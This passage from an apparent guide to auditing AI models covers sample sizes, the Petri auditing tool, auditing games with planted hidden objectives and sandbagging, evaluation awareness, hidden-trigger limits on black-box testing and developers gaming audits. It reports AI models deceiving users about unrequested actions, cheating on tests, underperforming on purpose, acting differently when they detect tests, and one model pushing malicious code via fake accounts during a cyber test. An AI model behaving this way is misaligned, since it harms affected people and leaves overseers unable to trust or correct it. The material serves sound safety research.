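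Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who gradually became psychotic. Four trained raters judged when each model first described the situation as a possible mental health problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7, and GPT-5.1 Thinking on day 14. Six other models took until days 21 to 26, and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never did.

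An audit that stopped after ten messages would have seen four models recognize the problem, but could not have distinguished the seven that recognized it later from the four that never did. Recognition didn't guarantee a good response, since neither version of GPT-5.1 ever advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. But the study ran only one conversation per model, and the messages grew more alarming as the conversation went on. The day of recognition is therefore specific to this script, not a general measure of how long a model takes.

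Newer models seem to handle these users better. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), one evaluator noted that GPT-4o became "more and more sycophantic", while another noted that GPT-5 calmed the user's delusional impulses. Other evaluators still found that GPT-5 entertained or reinforced delusions. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not enable harm in its baseline test, while smaller open models failed severely. In some of the smaller models, delusional language effectively prevented the model from intervening, so a longer conversation would not have helped.

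Quality can fall much sooner on everyday questions. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on later ones. Claude Haiku started at 72.3 and had lost 25 points by the third question. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so the drop does not prove that conversation length was the cause. But users still get worse answers, and a test made only of opening questions would miss this.

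The right length also depends on the topic. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a study of child safety, found that repeated follow-up questions weakened answers mainly on sensitive subjects such as self-harm, family and health, while answers to harmless questions were generally more stable. An auditor with a small budget can therefore run single turns on most topics and keep long conversations for sensitive ones, plus a few others chosen at random in case the auditor has misjudged which topics are sensitive.

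### Long agent tasks

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, such as sorting an inbox or fixing a program. Its failures can depend on instructions it received much earlier. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested this with 103 tasks in which nobody tried to trick the agent. Each task had a safety rule, such as asking for approval before deleting an email. The agent resumed its task after either a short history or a long one of 56 to 160 turns, and the user either repeated the rule then or left it in the earlier conversation.

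The table gives the share of runs in which GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule:

| | Short history | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| User repeats the rule | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Rule appears only earlier in the conversation | 1.0% | 12.4% |

All four cases had the same number of attempts, so extra attempts can't explain the increase. Length alone can't explain it either, because repeating the rule brought the rate back to 1.0%. Four other large models broke the rule in 8.9% to 9.7% of runs when it appeared only in the long history. The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, far less than current models can process.

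When Shen and colleagues added software that repeated old rules and checked each action before it took effect, they saw no such failures from GPT-5.5. An auditor should therefore test an agent with the safeguards it will have in use.

Changing a task's format can also help identify why an agent failed. *TurnFlow* (2026) took tasks that agents consistently failed over several turns and put all the information into one prompt. The agents then solved a substantial share of them, so those tasks had not been too hard in themselves.

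A failure may become visible long after the turn that caused it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 records of agents at work, some 200 steps long, and describes how one early error can compound over many later steps. An auditor who records only the final result might place the start of such a fault 100 steps too late. Failures can also cluster at a particular stage of a task, according to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), so a constant h is often a poor assumption for agents.

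For agents, counting opportunities to break the rule is better than counting turns, as Shen and colleagues do in their version of the turn-by-turn formula. Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant never to place an order without asking, and the assistant has a 1% chance of forgetting this each time it could order something. A conversation of 100 turns with two such opportunities has a 2% chance of revealing the fault. If the auditor creates 20 opportunities in the same 100 turns, the chance rises to 18%.

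## Running an adaptive, adversarial investigation

In a deep adversarial audit, the auditor can drop a dull topic after two turns or stay with a suspicious one for fifty. The findings therefore depend heavily on the auditor, who may be a person or an auditing agent (an AI model that plans and conducts the conversations itself).

### From a suspicion to a measured rate

The auditor starts with hypotheses about how the model might fail. For the shop's assistant, these could come from its instructions, customer complaints, earlier audits or known accidents with cleaning products. A useful hypothesis is specific enough to test, such as "the assistant promises a late refund if the customer keeps asking".

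Next, the auditor probes widely, with a few queries on each hypothesis and on some topics that nobody suspects, and looks for anything odd, even if it isn't a failure. In an earlier example, the assistant left out a safety warning in 1 of 5 answers about combining cleaning products and made a dangerous recommendation in 1 of 50. If this is one of 25 topics and the auditor has 650 queries, splitting them equally puts 26 on this topic and gives a 41% chance of seeing a dangerous recommendation. If the auditor instead starts with 20 queries on each topic, at least one answer about combining products will almost certainly lack a warning. Using the remaining 150 queries on that topic raises the chance of seeing a dangerous recommendation to about 96%.

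This works because the warning sign is more common than the failure and points to a single topic. If five topics look equally suspicious and share the 150 queries, the chance falls to about 63%. Fault C gives no sign before turn 15, so some early probes have to be long.

When an answer looks like a failure, the auditor tries to reproduce it. For example, if the assistant promises a forbidden refund at turn 16, the auditor can return to that point in the conversation and resend the last message. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing the promise, there is an 82% chance that 20 attempts won't produce it again, so an auditor who stops there may dismiss a real fault. A 95% chance of seeing the promise again requires about 300 attempts. That takes about 300 queries if the auditor can resume at turn 16, but 4,800 if every attempt has to replay the whole conversation. Once the auditor can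 reproduce the failure, they can change one detail at a time to find its cause.

The last step is to measure the failure rate on fresh queries, because the search does not produce one. If the assistant answers 500 logged questions about combining products and 10 of the answers fail, the estimated rate for that stratum is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%.

### How Petri automates the search

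Petri is open-source software that automates most of the wide search. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute also uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

The user writes seed instructions, each a short plain-language description of a situation to test. An auditor model turns each seed into a scenario, plays the audited model's user and makes up the results of any tools the audited model tries to use. For the shop, a seed might describe a customer who keeps bringing up a late return. The auditor model would then invent the customer, the order and the order system's replies, so nobody would have to build a fake order system.

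The auditor model can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different message. This removes the abandoned branch from the audited model's context, so a refusal there can't influence its later answers. Abandoned branches still count as attempts. If a failure at turn 10 took six tries to produce, a report that omits the five abandoned ones makes the model look easier to break than it was.

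A judge model then scores each transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and people read the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Anthropic found Petri most useful when researchers tracked the scores and read the transcripts carefully.

In the October 2025 pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. The models misbehaved in several ways, including deception, undermining human oversight and helping with harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic called the results very provisional, because 111 scenarios can't cover many unusual cases and the auditor models' abilities limit what the tests can find.

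The pilot also includes a good example of following up an odd result. Some models, acting as agents inside fictional companies, reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. The researchers varied the scenario one element at a time. Models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, and when the company's leaders were not involved. Some still reported companies when the acts were harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. A score alone would not have shown that the models reported companies partly because the situation resembled a familiar kind of story.

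Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 seeds. Each of two auditor models ran every seed once, producing 362 transcripts per audited model. Three judges from different companies scored all the transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the strongest results. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned.

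These scores can rank models but aren't failure rates, because they depend on how many seeds give a model the opportunity to misbehave. Two runs per seed are also too few to reliably catch infrequent behavior. If a seed brings out a behavior in 10% of conversations, there is an 81% chance that neither run shows it. A default Petri run is therefore a broad search, and the auditor should rerun the seeds that produce anything odd.

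Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026, so that no AI developer would control it. Version 3.0, released with the handover, connects Petri to Bloom, a tool for examining one chosen behavior in depth, according to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 seeds, 38 scoring dimensions and a default limit of 30 turns. A conversation that uses all 30 turns has a 15% chance of exposing Fault C, so an auditor would need 19 such conversations for a 95% chance of exposing it.

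An audit can also make a model look safer than it is because the auditor model is too well behaved to test it effectively. *ANCHOR* (2026) notes that existing auditing agents, when asked to play malicious users, either refuse or fail to elicit harmful actions.

### Auditing games

Nobody knows all the faults of a real model, so nobody can count how many an audit missed. In an auditing game, researchers train a fault into a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is. Auditing games are the only setting where researchers can count misses and so learn how much an unsuccessful search is worth as evidence.

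In March 2025, Anthropic published a game in which four human teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it did so. Three of the teams discovered the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

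An auditing agent can repeat an investigation as often as necessary. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that investigated a model with a hidden objective. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal workings, and it found the objective in 13% of its runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine the findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

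If each run had an independent 13% chance of finding the right answer and someone could always recognize it, four runs would give a 43% chance of success and ten would give 75%. Pooling many runs achieved only 42%, about what four runs would give under those assumptions. The runs may have shared blind spots, or the combining step may have passed over correct findings. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

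A second agent searched broadly, holding hundreds of conversations at once, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review. A third agent wrote tests for a behavior a researcher had named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behavior from one without it. The agent had more trouble with behaviors that were subtle, such as self-promotion, or hard to elicit, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*.

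### AuditBench

Results from one hidden objective may not apply to another. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 behaviors. One model always defers to users, even when they are wrong. Another withholds information that might help someone harm an animal, and a third praises the work of Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

Each behavior appears in four models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted it in two of them with example conversations and in the other two with invented documents describing a model that behaves this way. They then trained every model not to confess, using a milder method for one model in each pair and a stronger method for the other.

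The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior. Each of the 13 configurations had 16 runs on every model, for 896 runs per configuration.

| What the agent had in addition to plain chat | Successful runs |
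|---|---|
| Batches of varied texts for the model to continue outside its chat format | 58.0% |
| Batches of varied situations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of varied questions with the start of the model's answer supplied | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, without the automatic batches | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 Petri conversations | 30.9% |
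| Internal adjustments meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

These percentages measure how often the agent found the planted behavior, not how accurate its guesses were. An agent could make nine false accusations in a run and still succeed with the tenth guess. Because all 56 models had a planted behavior, the experiment also doesn't show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model.

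### Variety and persistence

Without the automatic batches, the three techniques at the top of the table did no better than plain chat. In the successful versions, a separate model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all and returned the answers. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it often didn't. For example, it never used text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

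Variety probably explains much of the improvement, but the agent also saw many more answers. The limit of 25,000 tokens applied only to what the agent wrote, so a batch of 100 prompts used little more of that limit than a single message. An auditor who pays for every query can't conclude from these results that varied prompts are better than the same number of persistent ones. To test that, the auditor would have to give both methods the same number of queries to the audited model.

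The case for varying the tools as well as the prompts is clearer. On one of the four models planted with skepticism about AI regulation, 1 of 16 runs with plain chat found the behavior, compared with 15 of 16 runs with each of two batch tools. If those shares are the true chances, an auditor would need to pool 43 independent runs of plain chat to have the same chance of finding the behavior as one run with either tool.

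Persistence matters when a behavior takes several turns to appear. With the Petri summaries, which came from conversations of up to 15 turns, the agent recognized excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with plain chat. Plain chat did better on the animal welfare behavior, with 60 successes compared with 37 for the summaries. Across both behaviors, the totals were almost equal, at 78 of 128 runs with the summaries and 77 with plain chat.

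The differences between behaviors are so large that testing another 14 behaviors could easily have reversed Petri's overall deficit of 4.6 points. The experiment also used Petri's first version with its standard seeds, which mostly concern opportunities for sabotage. An auditor who suspects something else should write seeds for it. The shop's auditor, for example, would learn little about cleaning advice from scenarios in which an agent tries to avoid being shut down.

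### Evidence that the agent didn't use

A tool can reveal a fault without the auditor noticing. One model had a planted behavior of becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for ordinary sycophancy and gave the wrong answer. In another case, a tool that lists the concepts active inside a model pointed to programming contests. The planted behavior was cheating on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.

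Tools can also lead the auditor away from a good approach. After reading the Petri summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did with plain chat. In half of these runs, it used its questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised on its own. The honesty adjustment did more damage, because the adjusted models often falsely confessed to misbehavior and the agent pursued those confessions.

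Human teams could make the same mistake with last year's audit report. A simple precaution is to have some auditors investigate before they read it and others after, then compare their findings.

Averaging results can also hide evidence. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless models. Anthropic's version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to judge the five models, and classified all of them correctly.

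The software alone exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. It had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts but left this out of its overall report, and their average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless models. A few high scores barely change an average. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 instead of 3, the average rises by less than 0.1. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those marked as merely bizarre.

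This test was easier than it may appear, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide from auditors. But the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. If the harmless models had behaved as well as the released ones, all three saboteurs would have stood out in the average scores.

### Black-box and white-box access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Black-box tests can prove that a failure exists, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can rule one out. Their example is a model that may adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect answers and look for bias, while one with white-box access can also test whether the user's politics can be inferred from the model's internal activity. If they can't,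 the model has no basis for that kind of bias.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also from 2024, treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have. Such access provides concrete evidence about the specific system being audited, and the same methods work however the system is built. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

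AuditBench seems to count against Casper and colleagues. On the models easiest to audit, adding a white-box tool raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained more strongly against confessing, white-box tools lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. The batch tools, which are black-box, did better than any white-box tool.

However, an ordinary customer couldn't use most of those batch tools, because they require control over the format in which text reaches the model or permission to write the start of its answer. Meridian Labs notes that many leading models no longer allow users to write the start of an answer. "Black-box" in AuditBench therefore means more access than an ordinary customer gets. An outside auditor should ask the developer for these options, which reveal far less about a model than its weights would.

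AuditBench also left out the white-box method that worked best in another auditing game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that hide their abilities during a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed. Another team spent 160 person-hours examining them with black-box methods and some tools for reading the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and wrongly accusing all three harmless models.

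In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models further. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models. But training also improved some of the harmless models, so the team still classified only two of five models correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

The two experiments probably differ because AuditBench's behaviors show up in a model's answers once the auditor asks the right question, so varied questions help. When a model imitates a weaker one, its answers look like honest failures, and more questions only produce more of them. The shop's three faults all show up in answers, so its auditor should spend money on queries before paying for white-box access. An auditor who has to establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability needs to be able to train it, and the AI Security Institute's *Auditing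 games for sandbagging detection* points out that outside testers often can't.

Information about a model's development may be as useful to auditors as access to its internals. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the auditing agent benefited most from interpretability tools, which help explain a model's internal activity, and from a search through the model's training data. Casper and colleagues add that auditors who know the results of a developer's own tests can concentrate on what those tests left out.

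White-box access raises security concerns because a leaked model could be misused. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model, or having them work on site, as nuclear inspectors do.

### How closely planted faults resemble natural ones

Auditors could use their success rate on planted faults to estimate how many natural faults they are likely to miss if the two kinds were equally hard to find. But there are reasons to expect that planted faults could be either easier or harder to find. Training a model on one narrow behavior can leave clear traces inside it, and Sheshadri and colleagues think these may make planted faults easier to find than faults that emerge gradually from ordinary training. The underperforming models in the institute's game may also have been unusually easy to restore, because they had been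 trained to underperform when a password was absent.

Other features make planted faults harder to find. The institute's team trained its models directly to underperform, so they never had to reason about when to do it. A model that developed the habit by itself might write such reasoning down where an auditor could read it. But it might also learn to resist the auditor's methods, which would make it harder to catch.

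AuditBench shows how much the planting method matters. It planted the same 14 behaviors in different ways. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the milder method against confession, and in 22.2% on models trained with example conversations and the stronger method. This 29-point gap is larger than the 22.5-point gap between plain chat and the best tool. On the harder models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

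The experiment's results therefore can't be used as detection rates for a real model, since nobody knows which training method for planting faults comes closest to how real faults arise. They are more useful for comparing auditors or tools, but only if the ranking holds across several such methods.

Planting can also add unintended faults. In the first version of AuditBench, an error in the training data caused some models to continue past their own answers and write the user's reply. The researchers found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from models with the stronger training against confession. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Without this correction, an auditor could have learned to recognize planted models by a flaw unrelated to the planted behavior.

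When the shop tests its own auditors, it should therefore plant the dangerous cleaning advice in several copies of the assistant, using different methods, and mix in copies that went through similar training without the fault. Finding the advice in every copy that contains it, without accusing any of the others, is stronger evidence of an auditor's skill than finding it in a single copy.

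## When the model or its developer can recognise the audit

A capable model may notice that the customer and the order in a Petri audit aren't real, and a developer may notice which account belongs to the auditor. If the model then behaves differently than it does with real customers, the audit measures the wrong behavior. Every sample-size formula so far assumes this doesn't happen.

### Why more queries don't help

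Suppose that the shop's assistant answers 1% of customers' ordinary queries wrongly but only 0.1% of test queries, because it recognizes every test and takes more care. The table shows what audits of three sizes would typically find:

| Test queries | Failures | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.02% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

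The interval narrows around 0.1%, and none of the three contains the 1% that customers experience. This is an example of non-sampling risk.

A model may also recognize only some of the tests. If it recognizes a share r of them:

measured failure rate = r × p_test + (1 − r) × p_use

Here r is the share of tests the model recognizes, p_test is its failure rate on those tests, and p_use is its failure rate on the rest, which is the same as in real use. If the model recognizes 90% of tests and never fails on those, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.1%. The auditor then needs 2,995 queries instead of 299 for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and 300 queries without a failure give an upper limit of 10% on the true rate instead of 1%. An auditor who knew r could correct for this, but a black-box auditor can count only the tests where recognition is explicit in the model's output.

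### How often models notice a test

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often that reasoning mentions a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), by researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, reports such counts for part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. In tests of whether the model behaves as intended, the share of samples in which it recognized this kind of test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This phase of training rewarded ability, included no tests of that kind and came before any safety training. The model also wrote more about how its work might be graded or monitored, even in a scenario where its reasoning did not get longer.

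A model can notice a test without writing that down. In one scenario that tempted o3 to falsify a log, reasoning about grading and monitoring fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the end of this phase and release, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether o3 learned to behave well for the right reasons or stopped writing its suspicions down. The trade publication Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, and this later drop is just as hard to interpret.

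*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as US models.

### Whether noticing changes behavior

Noticing a test matters to an auditor only if it changes how the model acts, and Apollo's experiments suggest that it can. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert misbehavior increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. OpenAI now says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 3 December 2026). The worry is that tests make these models look safer than they are.

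OpenAI's own measurements show that tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was for. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a warning that it would obey in real use.

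Hsu and Arnesen then varied what the models were told. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the correct objective shifted the success rate substantially, and stating a wrong one shifted it in the opposite direction. An auditor can repeat this experiment by stating the objective in a random subset of the tests. If the failure rate changes a lot, it depends on the information the model has about the test, and the auditor shouldn't apply it to ordinary use.

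A small experiment on two Anthropic models seems to contradict the first of these findings. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the models a task they could complete by cheating. Adding a sentence that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, and Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. But that sentence also hinted at what the test measured, so the result may agree with Hsu and Arnesen's. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative.

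The same post shows how a good score can mislead. On a set of tests built to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also exploited the flaws in an ordinary coding task that nobody had designed as a trap.

### Replaying a real incident

On 28 July 2026, the security team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cybersecurity test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst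 case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

In October, the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, based on simulated replays of the test. AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

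The attack rates alone can't settle this. With invented figures, two models that respond to their beliefs in exactly the same way can have very different results:

| | Notices the test | Attacks if it notices | Attacks if it doesn't | Overall attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 5% | 30% | 25% |
| Newer model | 80% | 5% | 30% | 10% |

The newer model attacks less than half as often, but it would be just as dangerous as the older one whenever it believed a situation was real. Comparing only the replays in which neither model mentions a test isn't a reliable fix, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. A safer method is to change the models' beliefs by randomly adding or removing clues that they are being tested, then compare their attack rates within each group.

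The institute tried one such change with Mythos 5, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the attack rate. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes its reasons as invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

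Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise auditors to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as simulated. The July incident supports this advice, since Mythos 5's output also described the situation as simulated while the model was attacking real people. Good behavior from a model that has detected the test deserves less weight. Neither kind of result gives a reliable failure rate for real use, because a test can also make models behave worse, as Hsu and Arnesen found.

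### Making tests harder to recognize

Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues do, removes most of the clues that reveal an audit, but it can't cover situations that have never occurred. Auditors have to invent scenarios for those, and they need a way to measure how realistic the scenarios look.

Asking a model whether a conversation is a test works badly, because models sometimes confidently label real use as a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, instead showed a judge model pairs of conversations, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to pick the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly, so a rate of 50% means it does no better than chance.

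They applied this to Petri with five scenarios, each a programming task with a test that no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade the audited model from changing the test. The realism win rate was 4.6% with default Petri and 32.8% when the auditor model could use real system prompts (a product's standing instructions), tool descriptions and code.

The audited model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic version. One explanation is that its cheating never depended on whether it noticed the test. Another is that 32.8% still isn't realistic enough, since some models may change their behavior only when they are almost certain that nobody is testing them. The experiment was also small, with 50 audits of each version. An increase in cheating from 20% to 45% would have had only about an 80% chance of reaching significance, and smaller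 changes could easily have gone unnoticed.

Real materials helped much less when the situation itself was suspicious. In a scenario where the model learned that it would be shut down and could prevent it, the win rate was near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding real materials raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also tended to see genuine conversations containing harmful requests as tests. A model that is careful whenever it suspects a test may therefore be careful with some real harmful requests too, so its behavior in tests and in use could differ less for these requests than for ordinary ones.

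The win rate depends on which real conversations are used in the comparison, and Kissane and colleagues had only 25 to 30 in each set. Their positive results cover only coding. Attempts to make audits of ordinary chat more realistic failed.

Another measure in Petri 2.0 is a classifier that checks each of the auditor model's actions before the audited model sees it, and returns implausible ones for rewriting. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds with specific names and places, and made the opportunities for misbehavior appear later and less obviously. Across the Claude models, the median drop in stated awareness of the test was 37.2% with the classifier, 21.7% with the new seeds and 47.3% with both. Anthropic has no concrete evidence yet of how these measures affect awareness that a model doesn't state.

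In the more realistic scenarios, some models no longer noticed the opportunity to misbehave. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 100 conversations when the opportunity is obvious. If it notices a subtler opportunity in only 60 of 100 conversations and misbehaves in 6, its measured rate falls from 10% to 6%, although it still misbehaves in a tenth of the conversations where it notices the opportunity. The auditor should therefore also count the conversations in which the model noticed the opportunity.

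### What a hidden trigger does to black-box tests

A model that behaves badly only when a situation looks real is one kind of model with a hidden trigger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, February 2026) proves a limit on what testing can reveal about such models.

The triggers appear in a share ε of test queries and a share δ of real ones. L is the extra harm per query when a trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor sends m random test queries and uses the answers to estimate the average harm in real use. However the auditor calculates the estimate, there is a model for which:

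expected error ≥ (δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

If m × ε is at most 1/6, the expected error is at least 5δL/24.

The proof compares a safe model with one that differs from it only when a trigger is present. The chance that m queries contain no trigger is (1 − ε)^m. Without a trigger, both models give the same answers, so the auditor must give the same estimate for both. Their true levels of harm differ by at least δL, so the error averaged over the two models is at least half the difference. Srivastava's more cautious derivation gives a quarter.

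Suppose a trigger appears in 1 of 10,000 test queries and 5% of real ones, and always causes a failure. The two models' failure rates in use are then 0% and 5%. After 1,000 test queries, the expected error is at least 1.1 percentage points for one of them. The auditor would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. If the trigger is the absence of any sign of a test, ε is zero, and the bound stays at δL/4 however many queries the auditor sends.

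The theorem assumes that the two models behave identically whenever no trigger is present, and that the auditor has no sample of real use. Srivastava constructs worst cases and doesn't claim that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. Real models also tend to reveal that they recognise an audit, for example by writing that they suspect a test.

For adaptive auditors, the corresponding bound is only (εL / 4) × (1 − mε). Its proof scatters the triggers so evenly that no answer helps the auditor predict the next one, but this makes the triggers as rare in real use as in testing. A separate proof allows triggers that are common in real use but practically impossible for the auditor to find. It relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions and on a secret key held by whoever sends the real queries.

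Evidence from real use closes much of the gap. If a trigger affects 5% of real queries, a random sample of 59 answers has a 95% chance of including an affected one. Without replays, however, the auditor finds the trigger only after customers have encountered it.

White-box access can also help if a probe can detect the trigger inside the model. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time both with and without a trigger. By Srivastava's bound, about 1.5 million samples of real use and as many test samples are enough to estimate the average harm to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. An auditor with that much real use could instead replay and score about 18,000 of the queries and get the same precision, by the standard inequality behind Srivastava's bound. A probe is more useful for explaining a failure or monitoring traffic that nobody scores.

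Training records and the developer's own test results can also show how a trigger might have arisen. Assessors who work inside a company, as in Transluce's pilot, may see some of this material.

### Developers who prepare for the audit

A developer can distort an audit even if the model never notices that it is being audited. Suppose the shop sees the auditor's questions about combining cleaning products and has the assistant corrected on only those questions. To detect this, the auditor can write 600 questions, show the shop a random 300, and keep the rest secret. If the assistant still fails on 2% of questions in general, the auditor should find about six failures among the secret questions and none among those the shop saw.

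The shop could also switch on a stricter filter for the week of the audit. Spreading the queries over randomly chosen days in a three-month period would leave only about 8% of them in any one week. The contract can permit this without giving the dates.

If the developer can recognize the auditor's account, it can treat that account differently. The auditor can send part of the sample through ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't link to the audit, preferably with the developer's advance permission, since its terms of use may forbid this. If the assistant fails on 2% of questions from a covert account and 0.2% from the known one, about 550 questions through each account give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Covert accounts don't stop the model from recognizing a test, because it receives the same messages through either account.

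### Checking which model answers

The developer, or a company that resells access to its model, could also send the auditor's queries to a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers' services in which about 45.8% failed an identity check. One service sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

In the IRIS test, the auditor asks a model for random digits or short random strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases, such as favoring certain digits. The auditor first collects answers from a trusted copy of the stated model and from likely substitutes, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The auditor then runs a small pilot to determine how many queries the test needs, sends that many to the suspect service, and checks whether the answers are less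 typical of the stated model than chance would explain.

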